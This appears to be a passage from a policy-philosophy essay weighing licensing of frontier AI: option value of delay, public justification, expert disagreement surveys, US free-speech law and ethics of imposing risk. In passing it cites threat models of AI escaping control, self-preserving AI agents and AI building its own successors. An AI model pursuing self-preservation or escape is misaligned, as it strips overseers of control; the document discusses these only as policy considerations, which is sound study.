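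These models count only people alive now. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objected that this leaves out future generations, whom many people care about. Haggstrom also thought most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. A reply to critics in the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* accepted that this narrow focus may not be correct, but defended studying it as one part of a more complicated ethical view.

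Once future generations count, L becomes enormous, because extinction would prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, whereas a delay of a few years would only postpone a better future. The utilitarian case for delay, which many people regard as straightforward, also assumes that a future without humans would be worthless. But an AI that killed everyone, unlike an asteroid, might go on to build a civilisation full of beings whose lives were worth living. A utilitarian who gives equal weight to all conscious beings can't dismiss that future merely because it has no humans in it. On this view, the usual case for delay rests on a non-utilitarian preference for the human species.

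A utilitarian could reply that AI systems may not be conscious, or may not care about anyone's welfare, but there is little evidence either way. An easier reply is that the case for delay isn't purely utilitarian. Most people are not utilitarians, and someone who wants their grandchildren to live, or thinks it would be wrong for a company's product to kill eight billion people, can support delay without comparing the total happiness of two civilisations. The argument does show that L depends on moral views as well as forecasts, so better data alone would not settle it.

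### The value of waiting

Delay also has a benefit that the break-even formula leaves out. Suppose a country can adopt a new technology now or in a year. If the technology is safe, it will bring 100 units of benefit. If it is harmful, it will do 200 units of damage and the country will be unable to remove it. The chance of harm is 30%. Adopting now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200, or 10 units, so an ordinary cost-benefit test favours it.

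But suppose that a year of research would reveal whether the technology was safe, and that waiting would reduce the benefit by 10 units. Waiting would then be worth 0.7 × 90, or 63 units, because the country would adopt the technology only if it was safe. The extra 53 units are the option value of waiting. Waiting has this value only because the harm is irreversible and the country expects to learn something. If the country learned nothing during the year, waiting and then adopting anyway would be worth just 3 units. If the country could abandon a harmful technology after losing only 10 units, adopting it at once would be worth 67 units.

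Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this idea to a model of a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best plan is to adopt the new technology first in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, then in others as confidence grows.

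In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster comes after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8%. If it happened, half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and the damage would be between one and five times what a sector produces. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption is slower at the higher growth rate because, in the model, a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, and because high growth makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay matters less.

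In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a technology too early because other people bear part of the damage. The state can improve the outcome by forbidding use in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough, which resembles a deployment licence. If social media companies profit from AI disinformation that damages democracy, they may be among the first to adopt AI even under a uniform tax, whereas a prohibition can make them the last. The model is about using a technology, not creating it, so a licence for training needs the further argument that training can itself lead to irreversible harm, for example because someone steals the finished AI model.

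Several changes to the assumptions would weaken or reverse the result. If every sector could switch back, there would be no reason to wait for more information. If the damage were smaller than the technology's benefits, adoption should still be gradual, but a faster-growing technology should spread faster. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption could also be best if regulators had another way to prevent misuse.

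The most important change concerns how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge grows at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that some harms show up only in real use. Suppose that in each of two years, full use of AI brings a benefit of 50 and, if AI is harmful, damage of 100. There is a 60% chance that it is harmful. Using it for the first year has an expected value of −10, but by the end of that year everyone knows whether it is harmful and can stop using it if it is. The second year therefore has an expected value of 0.4 × 50, or 20. The total is 10, so adopting AI in order to learn is worthwhile.

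If people could not stop, the second year would also be worth −10, and they should not begin. But irreversibility doesn't always rule out an early start. If the chance of harm in the same example were 52%, the best plan would be to begin with a little under half of the possible uses, because people would still learn something and would have less to regret if the uses proved harmful.

Delay therefore produces knowledge about some harms but not others. Laboratory tests can show whether a model writes malware, but not how it will affect students over several years, because students and teachers will change their behaviour in response. A regulator could require tests before release for the first kind of harm and a limited release for the second. Gans was writing mainly about job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. People could still change course after these, but not after human extinction.

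### Keeping the option to regulate

Winter and Bullock want to preserve a different option, the government's ability to act later. They oppose an early licensing regime like the one for medicines, because governments are bad at predicting technology and find it hard to change existing rules. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million.

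They would have governments spend almost without limit on preparation instead. Developers would report what their models can do, auditors would check the reports, and the law would protect employees who disclosed serious dangers. This would cost companies very little. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. It takes years to recruit experts and set up secure ways to share information, so a government that waited until the danger was obvious would probably be too late.

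A supporter of licensing could agree with nearly all of this and still disagree about when preparation should end. Winter and Bullock accept that substantive regulation may be necessary once transformative AI is imminent and dire risks are appearing, and someone who thinks both conditions are already met could use their reasoning to argue for a licence now. Reporting alone also can't stop a dangerous training run while the legislature debates.

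A legislature could pass a licensing law in advance and bring it into force only when a stated event occurs, for example when a test first showed that a model could help novices make a biological weapon. Developers would not need a licence until then, and the regulator would already have its staff when the law took effect. But the law would work only if someone ran the test in time, and a company that expected its next model to show this ability would have a reason to delay the test.

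## May the state restrict AI development on the strength of contested beliefs?

Suppose a legislature looks at the forecasts of AI catastrophe, decides to be cautious and passes a licensing law. A developer who has studied the same forecasts and thinks they are wrong now needs permission to train a model. The developer may admit that the legislators could be right, but object that they shouldn't impose their guess on people who reasonably disagree with it. The argument runs as follows:

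1. The state may limit people's freedom only for reasons that no reasonable person could reject.
2. A licensing law limits the freedom of AI developers and of people who want to use their models.
3. The reason for the law is a forecast that AI may cause a catastrophe.
4. Reasonable people can reject that forecast.
5. So the state may not pass the law for that reason.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the odds of extinction by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they call it a core principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They think justification matters most when a policy is expensive and its costs fall unevenly, as when a government stops companies from releasing models for anyone to download. They object only to using forecasts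 of extinction in public policy, and accept that companies may find them helpful.

The conclusion rules out only one reason for the law, which could still be justified on other grounds. For example, a rule requiring developers to guard their models' weights could still be justified by the danger of theft, which hardly anyone disputes.

### Resilience instead of permission

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommended that governments make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal and rely mainly on resilience against catastrophic risks. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. They developed the idea in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who thought AI dangerous enough to justify stopping companies from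 selling some products.

They call an intervention "extraordinary" if it restricts people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. A licensing law aimed at future catastrophes would have the first feature, but not the third if a legislature passed it after ordinary debate. Whether it had the second would depend on the danger. A developer is only indirectly involved if a criminal uses its model to attack a hospital, but nobody is more directly responsible than a developer that loses control of its own model.

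Kapoor and Narayanan oppose licensing partly because they expect its scope to grow. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are well known. The two also think freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to control those models too, and might soon be deciding which research people could publish.

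Kapoor and Narayanan would rather help hospitals, schools and power grids find the flaws in their computer systems before attackers do, and pay security experts who report such flaws. Governments could also improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures would be useful even if AI turned out to be harmless, so people who disagree about AI could accept them. They admit that the US government has done little of this. Resilience also has a limit, because humanity can't recover from extinction the way a hospital can recover from a cyberattack.

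In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), and wrote that resilience "must become central". They also said that they take recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to automate AI research) seriously and plan to measure progress towards it. Narayanan went further in a Substack note, arguing that people can stay in control as long as they oversee the process of building AI at enough points, but could lose that control if AI builds its own successors in a closed loop. Narayanan called this loop "arguably a much more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds".

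A law that required permission only for such a loop would be a narrow form of licensing. Its justification would also have to pass Narayanan and Kapoor's own test, since people disagree about how dangerous the loop would be.

### Public justification in Rawls and Gaus

Public justification is the requirement that state coercion rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. In the standard example, a government may be certain that a religion is true, but citizens who reject that religion will see a law based on it as mere force.

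In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asked citizens to argue about fundamental political questions from values that others could share. For factual claims, they were to rely on common sense and "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". He excluded elaborate economic theories if they were in dispute. A forecast that AI will cause human extinction looks more like one of those theories than like uncontroversial science.

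But Rawls applied this limit to constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, and licensing a few large companies may involve neither. He also gave special protection only to certain basic liberties, which include freedom of thought and speech but not the freedom to own a factory or to make whatever contracts one likes. His theory therefore gives model training much less protection if it is simply a business activity than if it is a form of speech.

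The philosopher Gerald Gaus was more suspicious of coercion. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), he began with a presumption of liberty, which means that people may act as they choose without justifying themselves, but anyone who wants to interfere must justify doing so. A law meets this burden only if every member of the public has sufficient reason to prefer it to having no law on the matter. Their reasons can differ; one person's may be religious and another's economic. But a single person with good enough reason to prefer no law can defeat it. On Gaus's view, if the permissive supporter in the earlier committee example had a well-founded preference for open development, they could defeat the licence even though the licence beat both rivals.

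Gaus based this veto on what people would have reason to believe after a respectable amount of thought. A developer who has studied the arguments about AI risk carefully and still finds them weak can perhaps defeat the law, but one who has never encountered them can't do so just by being unconcerned.

### Is a forecast like a religious belief?

A forecast seems different from a creed because both sides can recognise evidence for or against it. Holder distinguishes two meanings of a "public" reason. In the first, a reason is public if other people can examine the information and follow the steps. A forecast with published reasoning would pass this test, and one based on secret experiments would fail. In the second, people must generally accept the information and reasoning as adequate, so even a fully published forecast could fail.

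Holder explains that most theorists chose the second meaning because they doubted that moral claims have objective standards of correctness. That reason is weaker for forecasts, since AI either will or won't cause a catastrophe, whatever anyone thinks. One could therefore require general acceptance for the moral parts of an argument and only open reasoning for the factual parts. Holder is sceptical of such divisions and thinks laws are hard to justify because people disagree, whether or not the disagreement is moral. An engineer who must obey a law based on a forecast they consider false has much the same complaint as an atheist who must obey a religious law.

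In *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* (2016), the philosophers Karin Jønch-Clausen and Klemens Kappel examined the scientific part of Rawls's rule and pointed out that he had not explained when science counts as uncontroversial or why it should have a special status. They have also written about deep disagreements, in which people dispute the method of settling a question as well as the answer. Two chemists who disagree about whether some water contains lead can agree on a test, but a biologist and a creationist may not agree on what would count as evidence.

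People who disagree about AI share some standards of evidence but not others. They can watch a model try to write malware and agree on whether it succeeded. But some researchers think we should understand future AI by extrapolating cautiously from present systems, while others are willing to use thought experiments about far more advanced ones. A sceptic of the second approach rejects the method as well as the result. In this respect, a forecast of extinction is more like a religious belief than a forecast of cyberattacks is.

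A state can't rely only on facts that nobody disputes. Tobacco companies spent decades disputing the evidence that smoking causes cancer, and a rule against acting on disputed facts would have rewarded them for it. We need to know whether the people who reject forecasts of AI catastrophe have good reasons, which makes surveys of experts relevant.

### How much experts disagree, and why

The best-known estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe cover nearly the whole possible range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists the AI scientist Yann LeCun at 0%, Geoffrey Hinton at about 50% and the AI safety writer Eziezer Yudkowsky at almost 100%. These are famous people with strong views, so their estimates don't show what is typical. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a survey of thousands of published AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts.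 Roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance.

To find out what lay behind such differences, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers. About 10% replied, giving a sample of 111. Field asked how well they knew various technical ideas and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks.

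The answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that its users could control and, if necessary, switch off, while those in the other expected advanced AI to act more like an agent, with a drive to preserve itself. Field found that the people least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with AI safety research. Only 21% of the sample had a fair knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", the study of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

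Field concluded that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. If so, Gaus could discount that scepticism. But the evidence is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so knowledge accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, and they tended to know less than their colleagues about ordinary machine learning.

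Field also tested the explanation directly by having some participants read a short warning about AI or other technologies, and others a short news article that did not mention extinction. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have changed some minds, but opinions barely moved. A five-minute reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached that part of the survey. But few people changed their minds in the 2022 forecasting tournament either, despite months of debate and a financial incentive to persuade others. Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the disagreement, but much of the rest looks like reasonable disagreement between careful people over thin evidence.

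*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The researchers recruited 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The worst level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparably bad, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

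On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks. Their highest estimates were for dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21%). With "pragmatic" measures, both estimates fell to 12%, but the experts still gave every risk at least a 5% chance.

These numbers are averages and don't show a consensus for action. Saeri and colleagues reported that individual experts differed sharply on how likely the worst outcomes were. They also accept that their panel, made up of people who study AI risk and chose to take part, may worry more than other experts. And a $100 billion loss is far less severe than extinction. The study is better evidence that specialists expect serious trouble of some kind than that they expect the disaster Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about.

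### Replies to the objection

Even if the disagreement is reasonable, the first premise may be too strong, because it would also rule out regulations that most people accept. Regulators set limits on the public's radiation exposure from nuclear plants partly by assuming that even small doses raise the risk of cancer in proportion to their size. Some scientists think that very small doses do no harm, so if a reasonable scientist's dissent were enough to defeat a rule, these limits would be unjustified.

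Gaus might have accepted part of this result, since he thought his approach tended to favour a smaller state. Narayanan and Kapoor can avoid it, because they say that satisfying every reasonable person matters less when the stakes of a policy are lower, as when a government prepares for economic disruption. That is sensible, but it makes the principle's demands depend on the stakes, and a supporter of licensing can then argue that the stakes of a cheap licence for a few very rich companies are low. The radiation limits are also easier to justify than the licence, because everyone agrees that large doses of radiation kill people.

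A supporter of licensing could also say that leaving development free imposes its own contested judgement, that the risk is small enough to allow, on people who did not all agree to it. Because Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of evidence on those who want restrictions, they set aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk. That would be fair if the licence were the only source of coercion, but the state also protects AI companies by force. If protesters block the entrance to a data centre because they think the model inside could kill them, the police will remove them. A defender of the presumption of liberty can answer that the police would do the same for a bakery, so they aren't enforcing any view about AI. The success of this answer depends on whether exposing someone to a risk already interferes with their liberty. If it does, the presumption favours the developer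 no more than the people exposed.

Another reply is meant to avoid relying on the contested forecast. Nobody can reasonably deny that experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and that disagreement may itself be a reason for caution. If one mountain guide says the ice on a lake will hold and another says it won't, a walker can sensibly go round without deciding which guide is right.

The example works because both guides know about ice and the detour is short. Disagreement is a reason for caution only if the worried side has reasons that others take seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, ask whether anyone would act if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. Worries about AI seem to meet this condition, since three-quarters of Field's sample thought that researchers should be concerned, including many who weren't safety specialists. But the longer the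 detour, the more the walker needs to know about the odds, and people interpret the same odds very differently. Lina Khan, when chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% and called this optimistic. Disagreement alone can probably justify requiring tests and reports. Justifying an expensive licence would also require a decision rule such as minimax regret, which reasonable people can reject too.

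The last reply draws on Rawls's own theory. Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be or which generation they would belong to. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, argue that these people would care greatly about existential risk, because no generation would want earlier ones to have gambled with its existence. Porter and Gibbons also point out that Rawls put meeting citizens' basic needs ahead of even the basic liberties, because people can't use their liberties without food and safety.

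Voters know little about complicated risks, and politicians who want to win the next election have little reason to prevent a disaster decades away. Porter and Gibbons therefore conclude that Rawls's parties would have a significant, though perhaps not decisive, reason to allow experiments with some non-democratic systems. A regulator with unelected officials would be a much milder response to the same worry.

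But the argument can't establish that AI is one of the risks. Behind the veil, people know only general facts that are "well established and not controversial". Porter and Gibbons count nuclear war and engineered pandemics among these, but list AI with the wrong values among the dangers whose status is still disputed. So Rawls's parties would want institutions that took existential risks seriously, and might want them to investigate AI, but they would not know that AI development needed a licence.

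### Would an American court allow it?

The presumption of liberty is partly a matter of law in the United States, where the First Amendment protects freedom of speech. If building a model counts as speech, a developer could ask a court to strike down the licensing requirement. Mark and Scher (2025) examined how such a case might go in *Governing AI R&D*. When they wrote, the Supreme Court had never decided whether software or a language model's output was speech.

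The closest precedent is a 1990s case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, but the government treated such software as a weapon and required a licence. Bernstein argued that the code communicated ideas to other researchers, and a federal court agreed in 1996. On appeal, the judges distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so it doesn't bind courts across the country.

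Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think it probably doesn't protect the weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that nobody reads to learn what someone thinks. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architecture may express something even though its lift shafts don't. They expect courts to protect a model's outputs as the speech of the person using it, but not to give the model rights of its own.

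American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. In 1971 the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost because it could not show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a judge did stop a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Mark and Scher expect a law that classified AI research as secret to face the same very demanding test. An outright ban on development might face it too, if courts decided that development was speech.

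A licence has better prospects. Courts allow some licensing of speech if the law sets clear standards, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court and the government must justify a refusal. If officials refused a licence because a model gave instructions for making a biological weapon during a safety test, a court might say that they were regulating what the model could say. The government would then need a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. It could cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group to train terrorist organisations in conflict resolution, even without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think judges would find biological weapons a more convincing comparison than a loss of control over AI, which some might consider too abstract. The government would have an easier case if the tests concerned only what a model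 does, such as trying to escape from a secure computer.

The legal presumption is far weaker for activities that aren't speech. American courts uphold most business regulation if the legislature could have had a rational reason for it. In a 1993 case about cable television, the Supreme Court said this reason could be "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Narayanan and Kapoor's principle sets a much higher standard.

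Whether American courts treated a licensing law as regulating business or speech would matter most when a safety test was inconclusive. ControlAI's demand for a robust safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, which could probably survive in court if the law were treated as regulating business. If it were treated as regulating speech, the government would instead have to justify each refusal, and an official who could show only that nobody knew whether the model was dangerous would probably have to grant the licence.

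## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf?

A developer can object that a licensing law coerces them because of a forecast they reject. The developer's neighbours can complain that, if a frontier model could kill them, the company training it is exposing them and everyone else on Earth to a risk they never accepted.

A licence would give a company the state's permission, but it isn't obvious that this can replace the permission of the people at risk. Suppose a town council licenses a man to store fireworks in his garage. The police can no longer stop him, but the family next door still hasn't agreed to live beside the fireworks. Their complaint is weaker if they could vote for the council and speak at the hearing than if he had bribed an official to get the licence. How much weaker depends on what makes it permissible to put other people at risk.

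### A taxi and an atomic bomb

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge as it begins to lift and asks the family in the back whether to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5. Unlike the driver, Altman did not know the odds and had not asked the people at risk, and far more lives were at stake.

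The comparison is a little unfair, because five minutes is a trivial benefit and a powerful AI model might bring large ones. Häggström accepts that it might, but thinks the possible loss is greater still.

Häggström cites the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, as a precedent. Some physicists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own. OpenAI released the model even though the report added that the risks needed further research.

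The physicists' report is dated 1946, a year after the test, so the project's leaders can't have ignored its last sentence as a warning before the test. Physicists could also eventually settle the question of ignition by calculation, which isn't true of the danger from AI. But in both cases a few people made a decision for everyone while some doubt remained. The fact that we now know the atmosphere could not have ignited doesn't show that the project's leaders were entitled to take the chance.

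### Three theories of imposing risk

On a rights view, nobody may expose you to a risk of serious harm unless you consent or receive compensation. The philosopher Robert Nozick examined rules of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Compensation after the harm works for a dented car but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

A developer could try to pay people beforehand. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so compensating someone for a 1% risk of death would take $130,000. Paying eight billion people would take about $1,000 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. If the risk were one in a million, the payment would fall to $13 a person, or about $104 billion in total, which the largest technology companies could perhaps afford. Some people would still refuse the money. On this view, developing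 frontier AI wrongs people unless the risk is tiny or everyone agrees to it.

A strict consent rule would also forbid driving and flying. Every car journey puts pedestrians at some risk, and no airline could get the consent of everyone who lives under a flight path. A defender of rights can exempt very small risks, but then somebody has to say how small. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI. His own is 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström, who reports this, declines to name his own figure but thinks the present risk is well over 10% and far too high.

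Engineers have used much stricter limits. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, recall that Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, proposed a limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk in everyday life. Aaronson's 2%, spread over 20 years, would average 1,000 deaths a year per million, ten times Starr's limit.

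Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allows the risk. In the version T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), we compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh a death. But contractualists disagree about whether to judge each person's prospects beforehand or the outcomes afterwards. Before a flight, a villager on the route has only a minute chance of being hit by a falling aircraft, so the villager's complaint is weaker than the one passengers would have about losing air travel. Judging by outcomes seems to forbid flying, because a villager killed in a crash has a much stronger complaint than any passenger who would have had to take the train.

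The two methods also give different answers about frontier AI. Suppose that developing it carries a 1% chance of extinction. A healthy woman who would otherwise live another 50 years loses half a year of life expectancy. A man with a fatal disease has a 20% chance that AI research will cure him and give him 20 more years, so a ban would take four years off his life expectancy. If we compare their expected losses beforehand, his complaint against a ban is stronger than hers against development until the chance of extinction reaches about 8%. If we compare outcomes instead, she could lose 50 years and he only 20, so she can reject development however small the chance of extinction.

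Both verdicts are hard to accept, since the first might justify risking everyone's life for the sake of a few very ill people, and the second would rule out most useful technology. Contractualists also struggle to explain why eight billion deaths are worse than one, because they compare complaints one person at a time.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a view that fits ordinary life better. He started from a right not to be put at risk, but held that a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. For example, drivers endanger each other, but they all benefit from being able to travel.

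Frontier AI currently does badly by Hansson's standard. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot would die in an AI catastrophe along with an AI company's shareholders, but she imposes no comparable risk on them and owns none of the company. The exchange would be fairer if AI brought her cheap medicine or a share of the profits. The main problem with Hansson's view is deciding what the system includes. If it is frontier AI alone, the farmer gets little from it. If it is modern technology as a whole, she already benefits from vaccines and mobile phones, and a company could cite those benefits to excuse almost any new risk.

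A licence can do most to justify the risk on Hansson's view, because the state could require developers to share the benefits. It can also lower the risk, which weakens people's complaints on a contractualist view. On the strict rights view, a licence changes nothing unless the state may consent for the people at risk.

### Guardrails and a green light

In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) argue that the public should have to approve artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself, which they define as AI that performs every cognitive function at least as well as the median human. They say most of the debate has been about "guardrails", or ways to make development safer, when democracies also need to give a "greenlight" to the whole project. A licence with safety conditions is a guardrail, and it would amount to a green light only if a democratic body had first considered whether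 anyone should build such systems and decided that they should.

Companies have invited the public to comment on how their models should behave, but Lazar and Pascal point out that whoever asks for comments also controls the agenda. They don't think a company's board can represent the people whose lives AGI would change. They also cite human cloning as proof that societies can decline a technology.

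In his lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) asked "on what basis should the AI labs consider themselves democratically authorised" to pursue something so disruptive. He thought researchers had concentrated on making AI do good things and neglected the question of who was entitled to decide what those were. In later slides, *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, he still described the question of whether to build AGI as "obvious but under-examined".

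Authorisation matters to Lazar because anyone who governs will sometimes make mistakes that hurt people. Citizens have less of a complaint about an honest mistake if the official who made it was careful and democratically authorised. This applies even to citizens who could have voted but didn't. A company that appoints itself can't defend its mistakes this way.

An AI developer can't get a mandate to accept the risk on everyone's behalf from its customers. Lazar notes that if enough other people will agree to something whatever I do, my own agreement shows only that I would rather have its benefits than go without them. A woman who thinks AI is dangerous may subscribe to a chatbot for work because the danger would be the same if she stopped, so her subscription doesn't show that she approves of building the next model.

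A sceptic could answer that nobody voted on the printing press or the internet, which also transformed society. If every disruptive invention had needed public approval, a cautious majority could have stopped many good ones. This objection has some force against Lazar and Pascal, who base their demand mainly on how much AGI would change. It has less force against someone who bases the demand on the risk of death, because the printing press posed no risk of killing everyone.

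### An experiment on society

Doctors have long asked people to accept unknown risks. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, suggests treating a new technology as an experiment on society if people have little experience of using it. Google's camera glasses were such an experiment, unlike a bridge of a familiar design. A technology may already be too entrenched to remove when its effects show up in use.

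A doctor running a drug trial needs each patient's informed consent. Van de Poel thinks this rule can't be applied to technologies with collective risks. It is hard to identify everyone a nuclear meltdown might affect, and requiring all of them to agree would give each person a veto, however large the benefits to others. The information they would need may not exist. Hansson raised the same difficulty about vetoes. According to Häggström, Hansson also thinks that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because people can't opt out.

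Van de Poel therefore derived 16 conditions for a responsible experiment from the principles behind medical ethics, such as avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. Six of these conditions show what a frontier AI licence could and couldn't achieve.

| Condition | Could a licence meet it? |
|---|---|
| Experimenters first exhaust other reasonable ways to learn about the risks | Largely, by requiring laboratory tests before release |
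| Somebody is able and willing to stop | Yes, unless a thief has copied the model or it has escaped control |
| The experiment grows gradually | Yes, by limiting how far each model may exceed the last |
| A democratically legitimate body approves | Yes, for the citizens of that country |
| People can withdraw | They can refuse to use a model, but not escape a catastrophe |
| Harm is reversible, or its victims receive compensation | For some harms, but not for extinction |

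Van de Poel's scheme replaces individual consent with democratic approval. He recognised that a majority might then sacrifice a minority, and partly to prevent this he added rights to influence the experiment and to withdraw from it. One of the main protections is therefore missing when nobody can withdraw, as with a risk of extinction.

Van de Poel did not design his framework for such extreme dangers. He preferred learning in small steps to predicting disasters, and complained that stories about tiny robots consuming the planet had distracted people from more important problems with nanotechnology. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is equally far-fetched could use his conditions to defend a cautious release, while someone who thinks it likely would say that the last two conditions already rule out such a release.

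### Who could give approval?

A specialist regulator would know most about the risks, but knowledge alone doesn't entitle it to accept them for other people. The philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy", a term Rost (2026) cites in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a paper on whether a superintelligent AI could ever legitimately govern. A doctor may know better than you which operation you need, but that doesn't give the doctor a right to perform it. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies now both measure the risks and decide whether to accept them. They say Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring a risk, and that other people must decide whether to accept it.

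Legislatures often delegate decisions to experts, as when they let a central bank set interest rates. Rost explains that this works because the legislature can monitor the experts and take the power back. An AI regulator could get its authority in the same way, if the legislature decided how much risk was acceptable and left the regulator to judge whether a model exceeded it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* assigns the task of defining acceptable risk to a group that includes developers' own safety teams, standards bodies and affected members of the public. That group might produce a good definition, but the proposal leaves open who makes the final decision.

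A legislature certainly has a better claim to accept the risk on everyone's behalf than a president who approves models in secret, but most voters choose their representatives because of taxes, hospitals or immigration. Häggström wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed about it. A referendum would separate AI from other issues, but a yes-or-no vote is a crude way to settle a question that depends on the size of the risk and the conditions of the licence. The result could also be out of date within a year.

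The best-known demand for public approval is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The Labour peer Hunt writes in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that the statement calls for work on superintelligence to stop until scientists broadly agree that it can proceed safely and controllably, and until there is strong public support. By April 2026 the statement had more than 133,000 signatures, according to Rost, and the House of Lords had debated a moratorium.

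Scientific agreement would help settle how large the risk is, and public support would help settle whether people accept it. Requiring both conditions prevents scientists from accepting a risk on the public's behalf and the public from disregarding the evidence. But the signatories did not say how much support counts as strong, which public has to give it or who would measure it, so a government that wanted to lift the ban could choose a pollster likely to report strong support.

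### What the polls measure

In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute released with the Statement, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This figure combines people who could support a licence with a very demanding safety test and people who want a permanent ban.

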